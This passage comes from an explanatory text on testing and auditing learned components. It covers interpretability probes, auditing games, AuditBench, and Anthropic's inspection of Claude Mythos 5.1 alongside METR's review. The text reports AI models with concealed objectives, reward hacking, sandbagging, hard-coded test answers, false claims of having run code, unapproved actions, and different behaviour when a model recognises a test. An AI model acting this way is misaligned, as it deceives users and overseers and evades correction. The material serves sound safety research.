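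Global methods describe the model as a whole, but most of them depend on a collection of examples. Spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar heatmaps, needs enough examples to form a group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested it on nine datasets. Eight had 1,000 images each and included at least one group of only ten images that broke the link between the shortcut and the label. When the shortcut was the brightness of the background, the method separated the groups almost perfectly. When it was the opacity of a watermark, the method put 30 images in a group that should have had ten, and only 20 percent of the 30 belonged there. For four datasets, the researchers got no usable grouping, although they knew what they were looking for.

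Sorting every image correctly is harder than noticing one suspicious group, so these figures may understate how useful the method is for discovery. The method also grouped some tissue images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and some portraits by background colour. Nobody had planted those features, so the method had probably found real shortcuts while missing the one under test.

Another approach is to look for single decisions with unusual explanations. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that take both an image and a text. They measure how much each input contributes to a decision and flag decisions where the balance is unusual for that classifier. They planted a hospital marker in 6 percent of a set of radiology cases, and the method ranked every case that relied on the marker above every other case (an AUC of 1.000). With shortcuts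 in 2 percent of a set of digit images and texts, the AUC was 0.987. This is the best recent evidence that software can find shortcuts without being given a description of them. But the method can only find a shortcut if the cases examined include it, and it might miss a very common one, such as a tag on every image in a class, because decisions that rely on it may not look unusual.

For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) searches for simple rules that link a cue in the text to a label. Among texts with a different label, it then checks whether the model wrongly predicts the linked label more often with the cue than without it. The search can't find shortcuts that its rules can't express, and the check needs texts that contain the cue but have a different label. An equivalent check would have been impossible on the bone-age data, where only images in the pre-puberty class had a tag.

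Counterfactuals can partly overcome the sampling limit, because the search can add a signal that the original image lacks. If adding a tag is the easiest way to get a teenager's X-ray classified as "pre-puberty", the counterfactual may show a tag even though the analyst chose an untagged image. The *Reproducibility study* provides indirect evidence that this works. It generated counterfactuals for biased networks, used a separate unbiased model to select those that had changed only an irrelevant feature, and retrained the networks on them. Average accuracy across the four combinations of class and watermark rose from 51.3 to 79.6 percent in the watermark dataset described above, but average accuracy did not improve in one of the tissue datasets. However, none of these shortcuts was rare, and a generator that has seen few tags in training may never produce one.

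Methods that look inside the network may have the same problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into many separate features.

### Measuring the detection rate

A team that wants to rely on explanations can measure how well they work on its own kind of component. It can pick the faults it fears most from the hazard analysis and plant them, including some that are hard to see. The team should vary these faults, because *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, notes that techniques for detecting bias often cover only one type of bias and rely on prior knowledge of it.

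Tests should also vary how often the planted signals appear. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured patch to some of the dog images in a training set, and trained a new network at each of 17 levels, from 0 to 100 percent of those images. A team that measured detection at every level would learn how common a signal has to be before its analysts notice it.

The team must also confirm that each network has learned its planted fault, since otherwise there is nothing for an explanation to reveal. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs only to recordings of happy speech. The network's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which suggests it was using the coughs. A more direct check is to add coughs to other recordings and count how many the network then labels as happy.

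The test should also include networks without faults, because a method that flags every network would find every fault. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that its method detected 79 percent of planted shortcuts with no false positives. If people will read the explanations in the real review, the same people should read them in the test, without knowing which networks are faulty or what kinds of fault to expect.

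Suppose analysts find the fault in 15 of 20 faulty networks. The detection rate is 75 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 53 to 89 percent. To see what a clean review would then mean, let $\pi$ be the probability that the real component has such a fault, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false alarm rate. After a review that finds nothing, the probability of a fault is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

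If $\pi$ is 30 percent and $a$ is 20 percent, a detection rate of 75 percent lowers the probability of a fault to about 12 percent. With a detection rate of 25 percent, the probability falls only to 29 percent, so the review would have achieved almost nothing.

The team should report these rates alongside the explanations, broken down by type of fault, and state how it chose the inputs to explain. The rates for errors nobody suspects will probably be lower than those measured, because somebody had to think of every planted fault. The test is more realistic if people outside the team invent some of the faults and keep them secret until the analysts have finished.

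## Inspecting a language model before release

Paterson and colleagues described the working conditions of their sign detector with six features. Developers can't fit every use of a general language model into an ODD, because users ask for things as different as poems, working programs and advice about a rash. They also can't compare most outputs with a single right label.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its requirements for them in a usage policy and a statement of values it calls a constitution. Anthropic tests a new model by having other models converse with it, then scores the conversations for behaviours such as misleading users. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, covers about 4,100 such tests based on about 2,100 written scenarios.

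An output can also be correct and still break a requirement. In one of Anthropic's tests, the files for a coding task contained the solution, for example in a newer release of the same software. Copying it produces working code, so running the code doesn't reveal the problem. In 70.1 percent of cases, Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user.

Unwanted aims are the hardest design errors to test for. Training rewards a model for outputs that score well, so the model may learn to seek high scores instead of doing the work the scores are meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Like a shortcut, such an aim produces good outputs wherever the score and the real task agree. But a language model can also give false answers about its own aims, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is the main reason to inspect its internals.

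### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in dozens of layers. Each layer computes an activation, a list of thousands of numbers, for every token. Analysts can record an activation $h$, but its individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning.

A probe is a small classifier that analysts train on activations. To look for signs of lying, for example, they could collect passages in which the model wrote something true and others in which it wrote something that it had elsewhere identified as false. They record the activations from one layer and fit weights $w$ and $b$ so that

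$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the false passages and close to 0 for the true ones. They can then compute $p$ for new text. As with TCAV, someone has to name the concept first. The probe can also learn a shortcut of its own, for instance if most of the false passages were about politics. And a high $p$ shows that the information is present in that layer, but not that the model uses it.

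A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a named concept. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features from a long list, using as few of them as it can:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $\hat h$ is the activation rebuilt from the features. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j$$

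The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (2.1, 2.1), and the available features are the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). Using the first two at strength 2.1 each gives a perfect reconstruction with a total strength of 4.2. Using (0.7, 0.7) alone at strength 3 also gives a perfect reconstruction but has a smaller penalty, so training favours it.

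For each feature, analysts read the texts that activate it most, guess what those texts have in common, and label the feature accordingly. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview, lists labels including "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A feature labeled "security bypass" might also be active when the model merely reads a news story about a burglary.

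To find out whether a feature affects the output, analysts change the activation and watch what happens. One way is to run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question, and take the average difference between their activations. This difference is a steering vector $v$. The analysts add it while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the answers change as predicted, and adding a random vector of the same length does not change them that way, the direction influences the output. The experiment is similar to pasting the hospital tag onto an X-ray. A weakness of the experiment is that $h'$ may be an activation that no real text would produce.

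Newer tools use a second model that developers train to take an activation as input and describe it in words. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but they can be fluent and still wrong.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In an auditing game, researchers plant an unwanted behaviour in a language model and ask others to find it without telling them what it is. The planted-fault tests on image classifiers use the same idea. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward-hacking objective and then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

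This result was encouraging because nobody had told the teams what aim to look for. But it is a poor basis for estimating a detection rate. Even if the four teams count as independent trials, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 30 to 95 percent. All four also examined the same model with the same objective, so the game doesn't show how they would have done on a different one. No one can repeat the game with the same people either, because they now know the answer.

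In another game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) planted sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, in some models. Auditors who could only question the models and read their outputs could not identify the ones that did this.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, a model might slightly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, or give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

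The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described a model with that behaviour. At first, many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. This produced four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. The researchers confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

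The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In each run it could chat with the target and use one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. These are some of the success rates over all 56 models:

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | No | 35.5% |
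| Model continues plain text, helper model writes the openings | No | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, helper model sets up the conversations | No | 53.2% |
| Model continues a reply that a helper model has begun | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

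Good questioning beat every internal tool. The five internal tools did better than ordinary chat on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions. They averaged 46.9 percent on these models, compared with 40.2 percent for ordinary chat. On models with the stronger training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than ordinary chat.

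One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. With a tool that describes activations in words, the agent found it in 14 runs. But with either of two questioning techniques, it found the behaviour in 15 runs without access to the internals. For the models that favoured Anthropic's staff, no internal tool helped. When the agent had these models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

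Some tools found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them. Petri's summaries helped the agent find models that defer to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat) but distracted it from the models with strong views on animal welfare, which it found in only 37 runs, down from 60.

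The 58 percent for plain-text continuation probably overstates its success on a real unwanted aim. The technique succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents, presumably because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will write more of them. A model that learns an aim from rewards has no such documents to reproduce. For the models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average across tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of the four versions is closest to a future model's real faults, and they note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training.

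Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't be used to measure a false alarm rate. An agent allowed ten guesses will usually get at least nine wrong. Even if follow-up work ruled out every false lead, an audit that found nothing would lower a 30 percent chance of a fault to 15 percent if it detects 58 percent of faults, and only to 25 percent if it detects 22.2 percent.

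Internal tools may still be useful. A stronger investigator might make better use of them, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow as agents improve. They also cite Minder and colleagues (2025), whose agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training and identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. Developers have the earlier version of their own model, so they can make this comparison even when outside auditors can't.

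### How Anthropic inspected Claude Mythos 5.1

Before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic inspected it with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. The inspection started from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning. A Claude-based investigator read each transcript alongside the descriptions and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

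In one flagged transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It reported that the second won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code in that session. The tool's description at those words was that the model "never actually ran it" and was inventing an account of an experiment. The lack of code execution was enough to show that the report was false. The description adds evidence that the model internally represented the report as false, which makes it look more like a lie than a mistake.

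In other groups of findings, the model left out a caveat that its internal state marked as important, or treated a consequential action as approved when the user had never approved it. In some cases, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the readout suggested that it had decided before it began reasoning. If that is right, a reviewer who reads only the written reasoning would misjudge how the model decided. Anthropic had reported something similar in June about the previous model, Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions at the time.

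Anthropic concluded that these patterns matched those in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. But the inspection began with flagged transcripts, so it mostly explained conduct that already looked suspicious and had little chance of finding an aim that had never produced a suspicious transcript. All the activations also came from an early snapshot of the model, and the patterns may have weakened or strengthened before release. The tool that produced the descriptions can also be wrong. The closest measured evidence is from AuditBench, where similar tools were among the best of those that examine a model's internals but still did worse than good questioning.

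### When the model recognises a test

In one long test scenario, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a grader, but the tool's descriptions of the activations included terms such as "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's written reasoning included a brief passage about whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test.

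When a language model recognises that it is being tested, the test is less representative of real use, just as a sign detector's test is when it includes only summer drives. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of its test scenarios and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2 percent of the situations it takes to be real. It will misbehave in 0.2 × 2% = 0.4 percent of the test scenarios. In use, where few situations look like tests, the rate will be close to 2 percent.

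The bias can also make a test overstate the risk. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1's internal state represented the environment as fake and the model then took an unauthorised action, which it might have refused to take in a real setting. But a model that is more careless when it believes it is in a simulation still has a design error, because it will sometimes be mistaken. Anthropic now measures how often its models take seriously harmful actions after wrongly dismissing a setting that could be real, and Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5.

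Developers could compute the rate of misbehaviour only on scenarios that the model did not recognise as tests. Written remarks such as "this may be a test" are not enough to identify these scenarios, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but readouts of its internal representations can help. Few unrecognised scenarios may remain, however. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though it had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far.

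Another option is to suppress the recognition. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken recognition in the activations of Mythos Preview and then studied the effect of suppressing it. This directly tests whether recognition changes behavior, although suppressing it might also change other things about the model.

### METR's review of the risk report

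Anthropic brings this evidence together in periodic risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely". The report bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. The limitations it lists include that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

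In October, the AI evaluation organisation METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

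The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the argument without inspecting the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but none of the conclusions.

If a model is judged low-risk mainly because its capabilities are limited, that argument weakens with each stronger model, and developers have to make the case again. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was still low, but complained that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds come down to impressions: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe."

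## What a clean test record says about rare faults

Assessors don't have to rely on impressions when the evidence is a series of tests without a single failure. If a component fails on a share $p$ of inputs and the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

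$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 test images without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 percent. If each image shows a different stop sign and a car passes 200 signs in 1,000 miles, a detector at the limit would miss a sign about every 17,000 miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would then miss about six signs a day, and the clean test can't rule that out.

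The 95 percent means that a detector with a failure rate above the limit would fail at least once in 95 percent or more of such tests. The probability that this particular detector's failure rate is below the limit also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand, which the formula leaves out.

A single failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so a team that sees one failure needs 58 percent more tests to support the same claim. As with the Wilson interval, 10,000 video frames of 50 signs may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, which would raise the limit to about 6 percent even with no failures.

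A clean record limits only the rate of failures that the checkers would have noticed. If they notice only half of all failures, the upper limit on the total failure rate doubles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using a model that may be wrong.

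### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation often uses a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it looks, because 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. But showing by testing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night.

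In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

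Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for what a clean record supports. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of at least $t$ more is

$$\Pr(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of another billion.

Engineers have tried to get around this by repeatedly testing a program until it fails and repairing the fault, then extrapolating the trend in the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

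The later repairs take so long because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A learned component has no list of separate bugs, but the same pattern is likely. Testers will find a weakness that appears in heavy rain long before one that appears only when rain, low sun and a damaged sign occur together.

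Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions of a program vote on each answer, and each version has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail together is about 3 in 10 billion per hour. If they share some weaknesses, that chance might be 1 in 10 million. A team that tested for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure, so it might accept the estimate that assumes independence, which is about 300 times too low.

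Testing is more feasible for systems that make few decisions. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's target takes about 16 months of testing. Computers can also process X-rays quickly, so the main obstacle for a bone-age network would be getting enough independent images with reliable labels.

Another option is to design the larger system so that it doesn't need such a reliable component. Littlewood and Strigini mention British guidance that assessors of nuclear plants should never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the $3/n$ rule, 30,000 clean demands would support that figure, and running that many tests is feasible. Separate safety mechanisms then have to provide the rest of the protection.

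### Driving 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the distances needed for 95 percent confidence, and the time this would take 100 cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour:

| Event | To show a rate no higher than human drivers', if the cars have no failures | To measure the cars' rate to within 20 percent, if it equals human drivers' | To show a rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20 percent lower |
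|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The last column allows a 20 percent chance that the test fails to detect the improvement. The required distance grows as the improvement over human drivers shrinks. Showing that self-driving cars had just 5 percent fewer deaths per mile would take 215 billion miles.

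A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about six weeks, but the cars would already be in large-scale use by then, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to release them.

Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure in test drives, but we can infer the death rate from them only if self-driving cars have about the same ratio of deaths to crashes as human drivers. A car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions and still have a design error that makes it fail to detect people pushing bicycles at night. Such an error could multiply the death rate while hardly changing the number of crashes.

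### Adding what the assessor already knows

All these calculations use only the test results. Bayesian inference can include other knowledge as a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of that shape.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two limited statements from the assessor, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the method then searches all the priors that fit these statements for the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

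Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked through a case based on Kalra and Paddock's numbers. The claim is that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, so the limit is $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per mile. The developers aimed for cars 100 times safer, a rate of at most $\varepsilon = 1.09 \times 10^{-10}$. Before any road testing, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the developers met this goal.

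With no deaths in $n$ miles, the most pessimistic prior allows only two possibilities. It puts all of $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$, because any lower rate would make the clean record even more likely and so strengthen the claim. The remaining $1-\theta$ goes just above $p$, where the claim is false but a clean record is as easy to get as possible. The confidence in the claim after the test is then

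$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.9 and the cars drive 69 million miles without a death. Such a record has a probability of about 0.99 at the lower rate and 0.47 at the higher one, so

$$c = \frac{0.9 \times 0.99}{0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.47} \approx 0.95$$

That is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's method needs. But an assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence needs 476 million miles, far more than in their analysis. The same formula gives the other two rows:

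| Confidence beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Clean miles for 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The main objection to the method is that its conclusion depends mostly on the prior, as the bottom row shows. In the 90 percent case, 69 million miles of driving raise the confidence by only five percentage points. The assessor was already nearly sure of something much stronger than the claim. Littlewood and Strigini found the same thing in 1993. An observer who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours must essentially have believed it from the start.

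A developer's past successes are a weak basis for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight give 90 percent. But success here would mean that each of the eight earlier cars was 100 times safer than human drivers, and showing that for one of them by driving takes about 27.5 billion clean miles.

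Other evidence can better support the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods. A proof that covers the relevant inputs could also raise the prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly argues that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount. An advantage of the method is that the 90 percent is explicit, so other people can ask what supports it.

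Assessors of simple protection software can sometimes assign a probability that it has no faults. Each test the software passes then raises that probability slightly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out the possibility of fault-free software for self-driving cars, because software that relies on machine learning for such a complex task will have faults. The paper also extends the method to tests that may not be independent.

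"Conservative" describes only the prior, and the rest of the model can still be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of failure records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions when the records lack detail. For example, a log might list four failures of the braking monitor in 50,000 decisions without recording whether the car braked needlessly or failed to brake.

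### Faults that testers miss and users meet

The developers of a widely used component also need to consider how much more often people will use it than they tested it. Suppose a fault makes the component fail on a share $e$ of inputs. The probability that $m$ tests all miss the fault and at least one of $N$ later uses triggers it is

$$(1-e)^m \times \left[1-(1-e)^N\right]$$

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with a harmful request on one prompt in 100 million. A million test prompts have a 99 percent chance of missing the fault. Ten billion prompts from users will almost certainly trigger it, with about 100 failures expected. For other failure rates, the same numbers of tests and uses give:

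| Share of inputs that fail | Chance that the tests miss the fault | Expected failures in use | Chance that the tests miss it and users meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | 1 | 63% |
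| 1 in 100 billion | Almost 100% | 0.1 | 10% |

These chances assume that a fault exists and don't show how likely the component is to have one. A fault that affects one input in 100,000 will almost never get past a million tests, and one that affects one in 100 billion will probably never matter. The faults to worry about are those in between, which can easily survive testing and then cause failures.

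The expected harm from releasing the component after a clean test is the chance of missing a fault multiplied by the number of failures it would cause. This is largest for a fault that affects about one input in $m$, at roughly $0.37 \times N/m$, or 3,700 failures in this example. Reducing that figure tenfold takes ten times as many tests, and a component may have many such faults.

Importance sampling can reveal a rare fault if the testers know which inputs to make more common. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous, even during a test.

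### Forecasting from near-failures

A test that records only passes and failures discards information about how close each pass came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues used this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to forecast failures that had not yet happened. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses almost every time may still have a small probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer. For a specific harmful answer, the researchers calculated $p$ directly from the probabilities the model gave to each word. For more general behaviours, they ran the same prompt many times and counted how often the behaviour appeared.

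They then converted each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

On this scale, the highest scores often follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the number of prompts expected in use.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has at least a $10^{-8}$ chance of getting the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent halves from 8 to 4, so the score rises by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the score rises by the same amount for each further factor of ten, one prompt in 10,000 will have at least a $10^{-2}$ chance, and one in 100,000 will have at least a $10^{-1}$ chance. Even if the harmful answer never appeared in the test, we can therefore estimate that the worst of 100,000 prompts will probably get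 it about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000.

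The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low in 72 percent.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

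The method did better at forecasting whether a model would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increases its own power, in multiple-choice questions. The researchers varied the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer under any of them. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how the model behaves on open-ended tasks.

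Developers also need to add up small risks. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 percent, although no single prompt looks dangerous. Developers can also use the forecast scores to estimate this total risk, which Jones and colleagues found to be high in cases where every individual risk was low.

They also list several limits. With only ten scores, the line depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. The largest deployments they simulated were about 1,000 times the size of the test, but a real model may receive billions of prompts. They also drew test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

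### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors in these forecasts come from. For a large test, the difference between the forecast and the highest score in use is approximately

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = T + C - G$$

$T$ is noise from the chance selection of test and deployment inputs. Its distribution is the same for every model apart from its scale. With the usual way of fitting the line, it makes forecasts slightly too high on average. $C$ comes from curvature, and makes the forecast too low if the scores climb faster than a straight line as inputs get rarer, or too high if they level off. $G$ appears when users send a rare, risky kind of input that the test set doesn't contain. It is never negative, so it can only make the forecast too low.

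A later test of the method used prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that were marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. The risk was the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

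This is much worse than the result Jones and colleagues reported, in which 34 percent of forecasts were too low. A likely reason is that their prompts for each substance all came from one model following one instruction, so they varied less than real users' prompts and a small sample was fairly representative.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, forecast the worst scores in the large part from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

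The first test of this method used a language model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3 percent of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with this method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary training to keep the password secret.

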